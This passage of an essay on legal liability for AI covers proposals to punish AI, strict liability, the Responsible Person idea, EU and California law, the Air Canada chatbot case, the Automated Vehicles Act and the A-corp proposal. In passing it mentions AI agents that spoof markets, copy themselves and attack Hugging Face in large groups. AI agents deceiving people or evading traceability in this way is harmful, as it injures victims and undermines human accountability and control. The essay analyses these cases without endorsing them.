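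- A court could attribute a human's guilty state of mind to the program, as courts do with companies and their employees. This wouldn't help in the Harvard case, where no human had one.
- Legislators could create offences for AI that require no guilty state of mind. Punishing people in this way can be unjust, and although the injustice may not apply to a program, convicting something without fault could weaken the condemnation that a conviction is supposed to express.
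- Courts could work out what counts as intention or knowledge in a program. For example, they might ask whether it could take other people's interests into account but gave them too little weight.

Abbott and Sarch think these answers make punishing AI coherent, but they still reject it. Legislators would have to make AI systems legal persons, and perhaps change the rule that every crime needs a voluntary act. Courts might need experts to explain how each program worked. Abbott and Sarch also fear "rights creep", in which a legal person that starts with only duties gradually acquires rights. For example, the Supreme Court gave American companies a right to spend money on elections in the 2010 case *Citizens United*.

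They think smaller changes could produce most of the benefits. Legislators could make it a crime to use AI maliciously or to fail to test and monitor it responsibly, and expand civil liability to compensate victims. They could also require each AI system to have a "Responsible Person" who would answer for it in hard cases.

This seems right about deterrence. If the aim is to make developers careful, penalising them directly is simpler than convicting their software. But no penalty can make someone take precautions against a specific danger that nobody could foresee. In such cases, a penalty can only encourage more testing or discourage firms from using such systems at all.

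Holding a Responsible Person liable instead of punishing the machine could also mean punishing someone innocent. Abbott and Sarch reject strict criminal liability for developers because it punishes innocent people, but they suggest that the Responsible Person's liability might sometimes be strict. That person would at least know the risk before taking the job. But if they had done everything they reasonably could, the law would be punishing someone who could suffer and didn't deserve it, in place of a program that probably couldn't suffer.

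### What lawmakers have done

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a form of "electronic personality" for robots, mainly so that robots could pay for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and the Commission never proposed it. The EU instead revised its product liability rules in 2024 to cover software, and member states must apply the new rules from December 2026. A manufacturer whose defective program injures someone will then have to pay even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. The main purpose of this liability is to compensate victims, and it doesn't rest on desert or, for the most part, on control.

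Companies have occasionally tried to shift responsibility to their software. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares for bereaved travellers, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay. Ungless and colleagues mention the case as an attempt at "agency laundering", in which someone uses an algorithm to distance themselves from something they are responsible for.

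A California statute, AB 316, has ruled out a similar defence in civil cases since January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This helps victims get compensation and gives firms a reason to be careful, but it leaves open whether a machine can be to blame.

AB 316 would stop the firm from defending itself by blaming the trading agent, but it leaves other defences alone, including arguments about causation and foreseeability. The firm could still argue that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the spoofing, and if that defence succeeded, the victims might get nothing.

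In September 2026 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law in the United States, insisted that AI agents are tools. If they are, a firm that deceives its customers through an agent is as responsible as if it had sent them a misleading letter. This is a sensible way for a regulator to keep control over firms without having to decide what a machine deserves. But calling the agent a tool doesn't settle how careful the firm had to be. A carpenter is responsible for hitting someone with a hammer, but not always for an injury caused by a hidden flaw in its handle.

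In a 2025 discussion paper, the Law Commission of England and Wales, an independent body that recommends legal reforms, noted that AI systems currently have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. It added that their independence may leave "liability gaps", where no person or company is liable for the harm they cause. The Commission raised the possibility of giving some systems legal personality, but recognised that developers might use this to shield themselves from liability. The paper was meant to start a discussion and recommended no reforms. Its concern with liability gaps is mostly about who should answer and pay for harm, so it doesn't depend on whether the machine deserves punishment or on control over the machine.

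The Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission have already helped to close one such gap. On their recommendation, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the person in the driving seat immunity from prosecution for how a car drives while it is driving itself. A company must be responsible for how each authorised self-driving car behaves, and if the car drives badly, regulators can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation. The company resembles Abbott and Sarch's Responsible Person, but most of the sanctions are regulatory rather than criminal. They are based on the company's control over the car and do not require treating the passenger or the car as guilty.

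This works for cars because cars have number plates. Software agents are harder to trace, since they can copy themselves or work in large groups, like the hundreds that attacked Hugging Face. To deal with this, the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed a new kind of company in 2026, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". People would own an A-corp and AI agents would run it. It could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name, so a victim would know whom to sue even if she didn't know which copy of which model had cheated her.

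The A-corp also avoids the problem of choosing the offender from a thousand copies. If one copy spoofs on behalf of an A-corp, the A-corp pays, and a court doesn't have to decide whether the other 999 are guilty. The A-corp's assets would be available to compensate victims, and agents that needed its money and computing power for their goals would have a reason not to let other agents misuse its name. The proposal therefore rests on control and compensation, without any claim that an A-corp or its agents could deserve anything.

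A fine can't take more than an A-corp holds, as with the trading agent's account. Unless the law required every A-corp to keep a minimum amount of money or buy insurance, a firm could put its riskiest agents in an A-corp with almost no money. Fines would then do little to deter the agents, and victims would know whom to sue but have little to collect.
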